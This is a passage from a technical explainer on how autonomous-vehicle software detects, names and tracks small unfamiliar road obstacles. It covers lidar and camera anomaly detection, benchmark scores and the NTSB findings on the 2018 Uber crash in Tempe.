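Ramos and colleagues added a neural network that looks at the colours and patterns in a single image. It learned that the objects are all small and at least partly surrounded by road. The team trained it on images from Lost and Found and from Cityscapes, a collection of ordinary street scenes. Obstacles fill so few pixels that the network could have scored well in training while missing them, so the team had to give them extra weight.

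The team then compared several systems on the Lost and Found test frames, with objects 5 to 110 metres away:

| System | Objects detected | False segments per frame | Frames with a false segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older stixel method with a model of the whole road | 17.7% | 41.6 | 60.0% |
| Patch test | 55.4% | 0.57 | 28.0% |
| Neural network | 73.8% | 0.10 | 5.3% |
| Patch test and network must agree | 42.1% | 0.009 | 0.3% |
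| Either one is enough | 84.1% | 0.67 | 30.4% |
| Weighted combination | 82.8% | 0.50 | 24.4% |

The weighted combination uses the patch test, the network and the raw disparities to estimate how likely each segment is to be real. It detects 50% more objects than the patch test alone, with 13% fewer false segments. The network alone may be the better choice, because its detection rate is nine percentage points lower than the combination's but it produces only a fifth as many false segments. Requiring the patch test and the network to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses more than half the objects.

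Distance explains much of the difference. The patch test did better than the network within 30 metres, where objects cover enough pixels to show their shape. Beyond that, the patch test's performance dropped while the network continued to perform well. The patch test detected more than 90% of objects only when they were over 20 pixels tall in the image, which for a 15 cm object means within about 15 metres. The combination detected over 90% of objects at distances up to 50 metres. In one scene, it detected two 5 cm high objects from 42 metres, while the patch test missed both. With the braking assumed here, a car travelling at about 71 km/h can stop within 42 metres.

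The patch test helped in another scene, where a small child was riding a toy car. The team had trained the network to treat pedestrians and vehicles as background, because other software was meant to handle them, and the network labelled only part of the child and toy as an obstacle. The patch test detected the whole shape, and the combined system kept the whole shape in its output.

These figures are generous. Ramos and colleagues counted an object as detected if a single segment overlapped it sufficiently, and they call the resulting detection rate an approximate upper bound. They also ignored false segments within 10 pixels of a real object. With those included, the patch test produced about five false segments per frame, roughly ten times the figure in the table. But they chose the scenes to be unusually hard, and in ordinary driving the combined system produced one false alarm every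 2 km.

That is still too many false alarms for a car to brake at each one. At 100 km/h, a car covers 2 km in 72 seconds. Many false alarms fall outside the car's path, and later stages of the software can wait for more frames before acting, but waiting leaves less distance to stop.

### A lidar detector with provable limits

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by Bansal's group, proves when a lidar method called Depth Clustering must detect an object, whereas a test set shows how often a detector worked on particular recordings. The safety layer described in the previous section is based on the geometry in this proof.

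Depth Clustering starts at the lowest laser point in each vertical column and calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope is close to 0° along a level road and 90° up a vertical face. When the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in the group's tests), the software labels the new point and those above it as an obstacle.

According to the proof, the software always detects an upright object on a level road if at least two beams strike it. If only one beam does, the software detects the object only if the line from the last road point to the point on the object is steeper than 10°.

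At motorway distances, one beam striking a low object is rarely enough for the software to detect it. If the 15 cm timber is 93 metres from the example lidar on the car's roof and a beam strikes it 14 cm up, the next beam down reaches the road about a metre in front of it. The slope between the two points is only 8°, so the software treats the timber as road. The slope would be steep enough only if the beam struck the top half-centimetre of the timber.

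The group also calculated the height of the shortest object that the method is certain to detect, using the lidar settings from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings. That height was under half a metre at every distance within the lidar's 75-metre range. The guarantee therefore covers cars and standing adults throughout the range, but it doesn't cover a 15 cm timber at every distance.

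The guarantee also depends on three conditions:

- Each beam that strikes something solid must return a strong enough echo. Rain, fog and dust can prevent this, as can surfaces that absorb most of the light.
- The object must be wide enough for a laser point to land on it. The minimum is about 17 cm at 75 metres, so a narrow plank lying end-on could be missed.
- At least one laser point must land on the road in front of the object. With this lidar, that excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres.

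The basic proof assumes exact distance measurements, but the group extends the formulas to small range errors, hills, raised objects and sloping faces. The software still cannot detect an object whose face slopes less than the threshold. A loading ramp 15 cm high and 1.5 metres long, with its low end towards the car, rises at less than 6°, so the software may classify it as road even at close range.

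After separating obstacles from road, Depth Clustering also groups points and filters out noise to reduce false alarms. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out these steps, so the proof does not cover them. The filter could still remove an object that passes the proven test.

The group checked the method on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset. Of 7,565 labelled instances of objects that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object, and in ten the software had split a vehicle into pieces. The labels covered vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method detects lost cargo.

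In a later simulation, Bansal and colleagues used the method to calculate a safe speed for approaching an obstacle 0.75 metres high, chosen to represent the back of a saloon car. With braking of 7.5 m/s², the safe speed was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). Below that speed, the safety layer did as well as a car that braked fully from the start, even when the researchers made the main software miss the obstacle. A car braking that hard from 64 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, so the layer was guaranteed to detect the saloon only from about that distance. With the same simulated lidar, any guaranteed speed for a 15 cm timber would be much lower.

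### Occupancy grids and occupancy networks

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and estimates the probability that each is filled. In the classic version, a laser hit raises that probability and a beam passing through the cell lowers it. If each hit triples the odds, three hits take a cell from even odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. A flat grid doesn't divide the space by height, so beams passing above the timber can count as evidence that its cell is free.

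Learned occupancy networks make a similar map in three dimensions. *SHTOcc* (2025) gives the usual definition for cameras, in which the network takes one or more images and predicts a label, such as road, car or empty, for every small block of space (a voxel) within range. About 90% of the voxels are empty. In principle, a network can mark a voxel as filled without recognising the object, as it must to detect an unfamiliar obstacle.

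The size of the voxels determines how much detail the software keeps about a low object. If voxels are 40 cm on each side and the lowest layer rests on the road, a timber 15 cm high and 10 cm deep fills about 9% of each voxel it crosses. Software that labels each voxel by what most of its contents or laser points represent may label these voxels as road or empty space. If the software instead marks any partly filled voxel as occupied, the timber appears to be 40 cm high, and the planner can't determine whether the car could straddle it.

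Smaller voxels keep an object's shape, but the map needs many more of them. An area 80 metres square and 6.4 metres high contains 640,000 voxels at 40 cm, and about 328 million at 5 cm. Most are empty, so methods such as *SHTOcc* save computing by storing only the filled ones.

Recent tests also show lower scores at finer resolutions. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume shared by the prediction and the true map divided by the volume filled by either. On the driving scenes in *An Instance-Centric Panoptic Occupancy Prediction Benchmark for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the Symphonies method scored 32.6% with 50 cm voxels, 21.5% with 10 cm and 15.2% with 5 cm. *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D-3D Learning* (2026) reports a similar drop for pavement robots, from 41.2% with 20 cm voxels to 20.2% with 5 cm.

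Extra computation alone doesn't explain such results. In *Panoramic Multimodal Semantic Occupancy Prediction for Quadruped Robots* (2026), halving the voxel size from 40 to 20 cm slowed the four-legged robots' system only from 11.0 to 10.6 frames a second, but the IoU averaged over all classes fell from 23.3% to 18.3%. The researchers attribute this drop to a harder prediction task.

Coarse voxels can score higher without being better for finding timber, because they hide small errors in position. Suppose a timber is 10 cm deep and a network places it 5 cm too far away. With 5 cm voxels, the predicted and actual timber cover three rows between them and share only one, so the IoU is a third. With 50 cm voxels, both may lie in the same row, which gives a perfect score. A coarse map can hide the timber's real height in the same way.

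An overall IoU also depends mostly on large things such as roads and buildings, so a network could miss every 15 cm object in a test set and its score would barely fall. Scores for separate classes are more informative. On the driving benchmark, poles, traffic signs and traffic lights were harder than roads, buildings and vegetation. But poles are thin and tall, so their score doesn't measure how often a network detects objects that rise only 5, 10 or 15 cm above the road. For that purpose, the 2016 breakdown by distance and image height from Ramos and colleagues is still more useful than these newer scores.

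Some newer networks avoid a fixed voxel size by estimating occupancy at any point in space. *QueryOcc* (2025) uses this approach and can reproduce narrow structures that its coarse reference maps don't show. In one scene, though, it partly marked the space occupied by some thin poles as filled but failed to identify the poles. The indoor method in *AdaOcc* (2026) also has trouble with very small or thin objects, especially when they fill only a few voxels or are poorly visible to the cameras.

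## How software names an object it was not trained on

Once software detects something rising above the road, a classifier names it. Some classifiers name whole objects, and others label every pixel or laser point. They learn from images or lidar scans labelled by hand. Many camera networks are trained on the Cityscapes street scenes, whose standard list has 19 classes, such as road, car and person. A classifier limited to those classes has no name for timber, ladders or fire hoses.

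### From scores to probabilities

The network calculates a score z for each class, which is higher the better the class fits. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here k is one class, and the sum is over all classes. Suppose a network with three classes gives the 15 cm timber a score of 4.0 for road, 1.0 for vehicle and 0.5 for pedestrian. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, which add up to about 59. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.93 for road, 0.05 for vehicle and 0.03 for pedestrian, so the software labels the timber as road.

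The three probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". At best, 0.93 is the probability that the timber is road if it must be one of the three. Softmax also uses only the differences between the scores, so scores of −2.0, −5.0 and −5.5 give the same 0.93, although every class fits much worse. Doubling the original scores raises the figure to 0.997 without any new evidence about the object.

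The network can give the timber a high score for road because training penalised it only for misclassifying labelled examples, and none of those was a timber. The timber also lies in the middle of a road, where the right answer is nearly always "road". Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that roads and buildings supply most of the laser points in training, which biases a network towards those classes. In their example, a closed-set lidar model labels an armchair standing on the road as road.

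A more conspicuous object may get a different wrong label. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) show a chair that a lidar network classified as "other-vehicle" with high confidence. They found that large unfamiliar objects were often classified as pedestrians or vehicles.

### What each label tells the planner

An unusual low object can end up with one of four kinds of label, and each gives the planner different information.

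| Label | Is it solid? | How might it move? |
|---|---|---|
| Road | There is nothing to hit | It won't |
| Nearest known class, such as vehicle or pedestrian | Yes, and the car must not hit it | Like a vehicle or a pedestrian |
| Harmless matter, such as a bag or steam | No, the car can pass through or over it | It drifts with the wind |
| Unknown object | Not established | Not established |

Labeling an object as road is the most dangerous mistake, because the software then stops treating it as an object. The harmless category is risky because solid objects can end up in it, but developers still need the category. Lidar also detects exhaust steam and spray, and a car that stopped for all of it would make little progress.

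A system with no timber class can accurately label a piece of timber only as an "unknown object". The label comes with a position and a rough size, and the planning software has to assume the rest. The consequences of a wrong assumption depend on speed and traffic.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

To report an unknown object, software needs an anomaly score, a number that is high when the known classes fit badly. Anything above a chosen threshold counts as unknown. The simplest version uses the maximum softmax probability:

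anomaly score = 1 − max p(k)

The timber's score is 0.07. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) uses a score of this form to select suspicious parts of a camera image, with a threshold of 0.1, so the timber would not be selected.

Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

entropy = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally probable. The timber's entropy is 0.31. Entropy is calculated from the same misleading probabilities, so it can't recover the information that softmax discarded.

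The energy score goes back to the raw scores:

energy = −ln Σ exp(z(k))

The timber's energy is −4.08. If every score were 6 lower, softmax would still give 0.93 for road, but the energy would rise to 1.92, which shows that no class fits well. This helps only if the unfamiliar object receives low scores. A timber that scores 4.0 for road has the same energy as a patch of tarmac with the same three scores.

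### Regions that no class claims

Many newer networks propose a set of regions and give each one a class. For every pixel, a region has a mask value between 0 and 1 that expresses how firmly it includes that pixel. LARAD combines the two:

P(k) = Σ (region's probability of class k × region's mask value at the pixel)

The sum runs over all the proposed regions. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values don't have to add up to 1. If no region covers the timber, P is close to 0 for every class and the anomaly score, 1 − max P(k), is close to 1. A well-known method called "rejected by all" likewise gives the highest anomaly score to whatever doesn't match any known class.

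This method can miss an object when the road region extends over it. If the road region includes the timber with a mask value of 0.95, and the network is 98% sure that the region is road, P(road) is 0.93 and the timber's anomaly score returns to 0.07. A low, grey object that touches the tarmac on every side is more likely to cause this error than a sofa.

PixOOD, another camera method, compares each small patch of the image with typical examples of each known class. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe the steps. During training, the software condenses each class into 1,000 representative patches. For a new patch, it calculates a class score and the distance to the nearest representative, and combines them into one measure of fit. It then calculates F(k), the fraction of the training patches of class k that fit no better than this one:

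anomaly score = 1 − max F(k)

If only 2% of road patches fit the road class as badly as the timber does, and the timber fits every other class even worse, its anomaly score is 0.98. PixOOD needs no examples of unknown objects for training. But its patches are 14 pixels square, and at 93 metres the timber is about 3 pixels high, so any patch containing it is mostly tarmac.

### Benchmarks with camera images

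Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan are the usual public tests for camera methods. Nekrasov and colleagues list their contents:

| Test set | What it contains | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Objects that researchers placed on real streets, from the Lost and Found recordings | 275 |
| Fishyscapes Static | Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in | 1,000 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Varied photographs from the web | 100 |
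| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Objects that researchers placed on nine streets | 382 |

The obstacle track matches lost cargo more closely than the anomaly track, where the unusual object may be large and need not be on the road.

Both benchmarks score individual pixels, using two measures. Average precision (AP) ranks all pixels from most to least anomalous. For each pixel that belongs to an unknown object, it calculates the share of pixels ranked at or above it that also belong to unknown objects, then averages those shares. AP is 100% if every object pixel ranks above every normal one. FPR95 is the percentage of normal pixels that the software flags by mistake when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of object pixels.

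Mu and colleagues compare recent methods, including MultiShiftSeg, which trains on artificially altered scenes:

| Method | Obstacle track AP | Obstacle track FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by all | 91.80% | 0.50% | 70.81% | 6.30% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 95.29% | 0.07% | not given | not given |
| PixOOD | 88.90% | 0.30% | 93.55% | 0.54% |
| LARAD | 90.61% | 0.07% | 77.81% | 11.58% |

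MultiShiftSeg has the highest AP on the obstacle track, and PixOOD has the highest on Lost and Found. Progress has been fast, since a 2022 method in the same comparison reached only 5% on the obstacle track. LARAD does well on the obstacle track but poorly on Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues explain that it relies on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to the very small, isolated obstacles common in Lost and Found. A timber seen from motorway stopping distance is also very small and isolated.

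These scores also depend on which part of the image researchers score. The standard rules count only pixels on the road and pavement. When de Martino and colleagues scored whole frames from the original Lost and Found test set, the AP of their PixOOD version fell from 87.46% to 0.20% and its FPR95 rose from 1.81% to 70.49%, because the method flagged large areas beside the road. A car can ignore those alarms if its software can locate the road, but the benchmark takes the road's outline from human labels, which a car doesn't have. If the software mistakenly excluded the timber from the road area along with the verge, it would discard a correct alarm.

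To make PixOOD run at 75 frames a second on a computer suitable for vehicles, De Martino and colleagues shrank images to 640 pixels along the longer side. Their Lost and Found scores came from images 2,048 pixels wide, and shrinking one of those to 640 pixels reduces an object 6 pixels high to fewer than 2. In a test with artificial obstacles on railway tracks, going from 1,792 to 640 pixels cut one version's AP from 56.75% to 10.60%, though another version lost only about four percentage points.

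### A lidar benchmark

Spotting the Unexpected (STU), a dataset from Nekrasov and colleagues, tests the same ability in three dimensions. A car with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras recorded 70 sequences containing objects such as buckets, chairs, a computer monitor and a surfboard. The team staged 68 of the sequences and came across the objects in the other two on public roads. Nineteen sequences are for validation, and the labels of the other 51 are secret so that nobody can tune a method to them. The team checked that none of the objects appeared in the training data.

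A laser scan has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an unknown object. The scoring rules exclude any object that has fewer than five points or is more than 50 metres away. The scores therefore don't measure performance at motorway distances, and the five-point rule removes some of the hardest low objects within 50 metres.

The first results were poor. The best of the methods that Nekrasov and colleagues adapted from camera work reached an AP of 5.17% on the secret test. "Rejected by all", which scores over 90% on the camera obstacle track, managed 0.81%. Later methods have done much better, as the validation scores show:

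| Method | Sensors | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by all | Lidar | 1.64% | 100.00% |
| Relative Energy Learning | Lidar | 10.68% | 11.60% |
| LIDO | Lidar | 27.54% | 34.85% |
| ReinSeg | Lidar and eight cameras | 35.67% | 10.61% |
| Neural Distribution Prior | Lidar | 74.24% | 1.43% |

*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains an energy-based score with artificial unknown objects. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) presents LIDO, which models the features of the known classes and scores each point by how poorly it matches them. Its remaining uncertainty is mostly at the edges between classes, such as road and pavement, in rare classes and at long range. One measure isn't enough to compare the two methods, because LIDO has the better average precision (AP)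 but flags three times as many normal points as the energy-based method when catching 95% of the unknown-object points.

*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) adds camera images to LIDO. The software divides the ground into cells 25 cm across and, for each cell that contains laser points, retrieves relevant content from the eight camera images. That content can change the numbers describing each laser point by at most 10% of their overall size. LIDO's original formula then calculates the anomaly score. Without the 10% limit, the AP dropped sharply, to 18.43%.

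ReinSeg beats every method in its own comparison, which leaves out Neural Distribution Prior, whose published AP on the same validation sequences is twice as high. It is also unclear whether ReinSeg uses its camera images to identify the objects. When Zhang and colleagues supplied images from a different place on the same drive, the AP fell by only 0.7 points, to 34.96%. The software also shrinks each image and summarises it as a grid of 8 by 14 cells, which is too coarse to preserve much detail of a timber. The images may mostly contribute general information about the street.

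ReinSeg still raises many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 95% of the object points, it flags 20.55 million normal points in 1,960 scans, compared with 67.54 million for LIDO. ReinSeg therefore averages about 10,500 false alarms per scan, while the average scan has 45 points that belong to a real unknown object. Nearly all the false alarms are on the road surface.

### Learning from artificial unknown objects

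Li and colleagues obtained the high scores for Neural Distribution Prior partly by creating their own unknown objects. Their software picks a random patch of road in a lidar scan, raises part of it with a smooth random pattern and labels the lump as unknown. The lumps don't represent any particular kind of object, so the network can't just memorise a few kinds.

The network has a second set of scores for unfamiliar points, one for each known class, and uses both sets to calculate

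extended energy = ln (Σ exp(all scores) / Σ exp(known-class scores))

If the unfamiliar scores contribute nothing, the fraction is 1 and the result is 0. If their exponentials add up to nine times the total for the known classes, the result is ln 10, or about 2.3. Another learned weight corrects for some classes being far more common than others.

The artificial lumps made the most difference. Training only on leftover points that people had not assigned to a class, such as parking meters and bins, gave an AP of 2.09%. Adding the lumps and treating the leftover points as uncertain examples raised the AP to 58.69%, and adding the learned weight raised it to 74.24%. This is encouraging for low obstacles, since a lump in the road is more like a timber than a parked car is.

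Camera methods often train on images with foreign objects pasted in, so they may learn to notice odd textures instead of things in the wrong place. A traffic cone, for example, has a familiar texture but is a hazard in the middle of a lane. To address this, Mu and colleagues moved objects already present in Cityscapes scenes onto the road, creating more than 6,000 training images. Adding these images raised LARAD's average precision on a separate test set from 92.08% to 94.13%. The method still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains, presumably because neither had appeared in its training scenes.

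### How a high score can hide missed objects

Pixel and point scores give large objects more weight. Suppose a pallet covers 9,600 pixels in an image and four pieces of timber cover 100 each. A detector that ranks all the pallet's pixels first and all the timber's last misses four of the five objects but catches 96% of the object pixels. Its AP is about 96%, and its FPR95 is zero because the pallet alone supplies the required 95% of object pixels.

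Obstacle sizes are similarly uneven in real test sets. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, the average obstacle covers 0.10% of the image, with a standard deviation of 0.25%, so a minority of large obstacles makes up much of the total obstacle area.

Even a tiny false-alarm rate can also produce more wrongly flagged pixels than a distant object covers. If 40% of a two-megapixel image is road, an FPR95 of 0.07% means about 560 wrongly flagged pixels. A timber one metre wide and 93 metres away covers about 70 pixels in the example camera's image.

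STU therefore scores whole objects as well. Software groups the flagged points, and a group counts as a correct detection only if it overlaps the real object by at least 50%, measured as intersection over union. With TP for correct detections, FN for missed objects and FP for false ones, two of the measures are

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

recognition quality = TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

On the secret test, Neural Distribution Prior has an average precision (AP) of 61.31% but a recall of only 25.58%. A crude method that uses only the highest raw class score has an AP of 0.95% and a recall of 26.14%. Measured by recall, Neural Distribution Prior finds no more objects than the crude method, even though its AP is over sixty times higher.

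The improvement was in the number of false alarms. The published recall and recognition quality imply that the crude method reports about 89 false objects for each correct one, and Neural Distribution Prior about 1.5. The higher rate makes a detector unusable, but later stages might be able to filter out false objects at the lower rate. Recall may also understate how many objects the car can respond to, because the benchmark counts an armchair as missed when the software has flagged only 40% of its points, which may be enough for the car to brake. Even so, a developer who quoted only the AP would make the car seem to detect many more objects than it does.

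### Whether the car needs a name at all

If shape is enough to avoid a collision, as Bansal and colleagues argue, all this work on names may seem unnecessary. But a crumpled bag and a rock can have the same shape. Software that weighs one possibility against the other would calculate

odds of rock to bag = odds before measuring × (probability of this shape if rock / probability of this shape if bag)

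If a rock and a bag are equally likely to have the measured shape, the ratio of the two likelihoods is 1, and measuring the shape more precisely doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose nine out of ten objects with this shape on a certain road are bags and the rest are rocks. The probability of a rock is then 10%, however many laser points the car collects. If a camera also records a shiny, creased surface that is 20 times as likely on a bag as on a rock, the probability of a rock falls to about 0.6%.

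A slow shuttle bus might manage with shape alone, stopping for both bags and rocks. A car that is meant to drive over bags but never over rocks needs evidence about what the object is made of, which a name can convey compactly. The name also helps predict movement, because a sleeping dog and a sack of sand may look alike in lidar data but only the dog can get up. However, the name describes what is typical of a class, and an individual bag may contain bricks.

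### Names from language models

Vision-language models offer a much longer list of names. Their developers train them on images with captions, so that a picture and a phrase describing it produce similar lists of numbers. The software compares the numbers for a region of the image, v, with those for a phrase, t:

similarity = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

An open-vocabulary detector can name an object by comparing a vector for its image with a vector for each phrase on a list. The comparison often uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. An engineer can add "wooden beam" or "fire hose" to the list without retraining the detector. If nobody has added the right phrase, a system that always picks the closest one will give the object the wrong name, as a closed-set classifier would.

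Language can also improve an anomaly score without naming the object. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that aligning image features with text raised an existing method's AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 46.0% to 69.5%. However, PixOOD, which doesn't use language, scores 93.55% in the comparison by Mu and colleagues. They also criticize vision-language methods for having no explicit way to judge whether an object belongs where it is. Software could resolve the traffic cone case by combining the object's name with its position from lidar.

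Some systems go further and ask a language model how dangerous the object is. *Semantic Understanding of Road Scene*, a student project by Yeh and Zhu at Carnegie Mellon University, used an open-vocabulary detector to find objects on the road, another tool to describe them and ChatGPT to rate the danger. ChatGPT gave a toy car 2 out of 10 for physical damage, 6 for obstruction and 7 for secondary dangers, and the system averaged these to 5.

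The average is hard to use because the two higher ratings mostly reflect what might happen if the self-driving car stopped or swerved. A planner that braked because of them would be reacting to the danger of its own braking. None of the ratings includes the possibility that a child might run into the road after the toy, which is a good reason to slow down.

A language model may also leave out a hazard it can recognise. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models written medical cases that contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. The models reported the second finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings. But when asked for a detailed account of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in only 8% of cases, and the best of the four models did so in 53%.

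Shin found the same effect in 36 driving scenarios, but it was weaker, possibly because the hazards were more conspicuous. The scenarios were written descriptions, so they don't show how often a model would overlook a real hose in a camera image. The results still give developers a reason not to rely on a model told only to follow the car ahead. In a small test with 24 scenarios, a separate open-ended check recovered every finding that the first answer had left out. On the road, such a check has to be quick, because a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second.

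## When labels change or an object disappears from view

The labels and anomaly scores described so far come from single frames. A low object's label or score may change from one frame to the next, or the object may get neither. A detector may report the 15 cm timber in one lidar sweep, miss it in the next two and report it again in the fourth. Tracking software has to work out whether these reports belong to one object, where that object is now and whether it is moving.

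### How a track begins and ends

A typical tracker goes through five steps in every frame:

1. It predicts where each object that it is already tracking should be by now.
2. It matches new detections to those predictions, pairing the ones that lie within a set distance of each other. Some trackers also require the labels to agree.
3. It updates the position and speed of each matched object.
4. It starts a tentative track for any detection left over and confirms the track after several sightings. Many systems pass only confirmed tracks to the planner.
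5. It deletes a track after several frames without a match.

In a simple tracker, the calculations for the first and third steps are

predicted position = old position + speed × T

new position = predicted position + g × error

new speed = old speed + h × error / T

Here T is the time between frames, and the error is the detected position minus the predicted one. The weights g and h, between 0 and 1, set how far a new detection shifts the estimate. The widely used Kalman filter recalculates these weights in every frame from the expected errors of the sensor and the prediction.

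Suppose the timber is 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 110 km/h, and the tracker runs ten times a second. The car covers 3.1 metres per frame, so the tracker predicts a distance of 56.9 metres. The lidar measures 57.3 metres. If g is 0.4 and h is 0.1, the tracker's new distance estimate is 57.1 metres. It also estimates that the timber is moving forward along the road at 0.4 m/s, an error that later frames should correct.

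Software needs several detections of an object to estimate its speed well. If each position is off by about 20 cm, two detections a tenth of a second apart give a speed that is off by about 2.8 m/s, which is twice walking pace. Ten detections at the same interval reduce the error to about 0.2 m/s. Software that discards an object's earlier positions therefore loses most of its evidence about where the object is going.

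### Low objects that appear in only some frames

Suppose the tracker confirms a track after three sightings in a row. The time this takes depends heavily on how often the detector reports the object:

| Frames in which the detector reports the object | Average time to confirm | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 s | 11 m |
| 50% | 1.4 s | 43 m |
| 30% | 5.1 s | 157 m |

If the timber came within range at the example car's stopping distance of 93 metres and the detector reported it in 30% of frames, the car would reach it without a confirmed track in about 56% of approaches. The detection rate would actually rise as the car got closer, but confirming a track at 40 metres would be too late for the car to stop. The table also assumes that each miss is independent of the last, but the sensor may miss a timber lying between two laser beams for several sweeps in a row.

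A looser rule, such as three sightings in any five frames, confirms more real objects but also more false ones. For the timber with a 30% detection rate, it raises the chance of confirmation within the first five frames from 6% to 16%. For a strip of tar that causes a false detection in 5% of frames, the chance rises from about 0.04% to 0.12%. Because a car may pass thousands of tar strips in a day, even this small chance could lead to false confirmations.

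A tracker can also delete a confirmed object. At 5 km/h, the example car takes almost two seconds to cover the last 2.7 metres, where the bonnet hides the timber from its windscreen camera. If the tracker deletes a track after five missed detections, and no other sensor detects the timber, the track is gone after half a second, when the car still has 2 metres to go. The planner then treats the lane as clear.

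### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not a low object, but the case is relevant because the software's internal record is public. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, obtained the record from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software's labels and predictions changed.

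The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental ADS and a human operator in the driver's seat. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman, nearly 110 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
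| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal based on its label. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path.

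Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the woman would have moved about 3.6 metres across the road between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, nearly the width of a lane. That sideways movement was the best evidence of where she was going. When a label lasted for a few frames, the goal assigned to it was to travel along the road, but she was walking across it.

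Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted that the woman would cross, because it did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian from one frame to the next.

The car still had time to stop when the software, for the second time, predicted her path as a bicycle and expected her to continue along the left lane. The car was about 47 metres from the point of impact and needed about 43 metres to stop, given the delay and braking assumed earlier in this reference. One second later, the software placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer to the right of her. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved too far for that plan to work.

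At that point the software delayed braking for one second. According to the NTSB, Uber designed this "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It gave the software time to verify the hazard and find another path, and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator that the delay had begun.

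When the one-second delay ended, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alarm and began slowing the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The limit on how quickly braking could increase mattered as well as the one-second delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. If it had braked at once, but with deceleration increasing at no more than 5 m/s³, the impact speed would still have been about 56 km/h. With a limit of 20 m/s³, it would have been about 37 km/h.

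The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators.

Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

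Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to consider that a pedestrian might be trying to cross anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit (how quickly braking can increase) to 20 m/s³. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

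In Uber's own simulation, the revised software labelled the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked in time to avoid her. That result is plausible, but it comes from replaying a crash that the engineers already understood. Uber also reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, a much easier test than driving at 45 mph.

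### San Francisco, 2023

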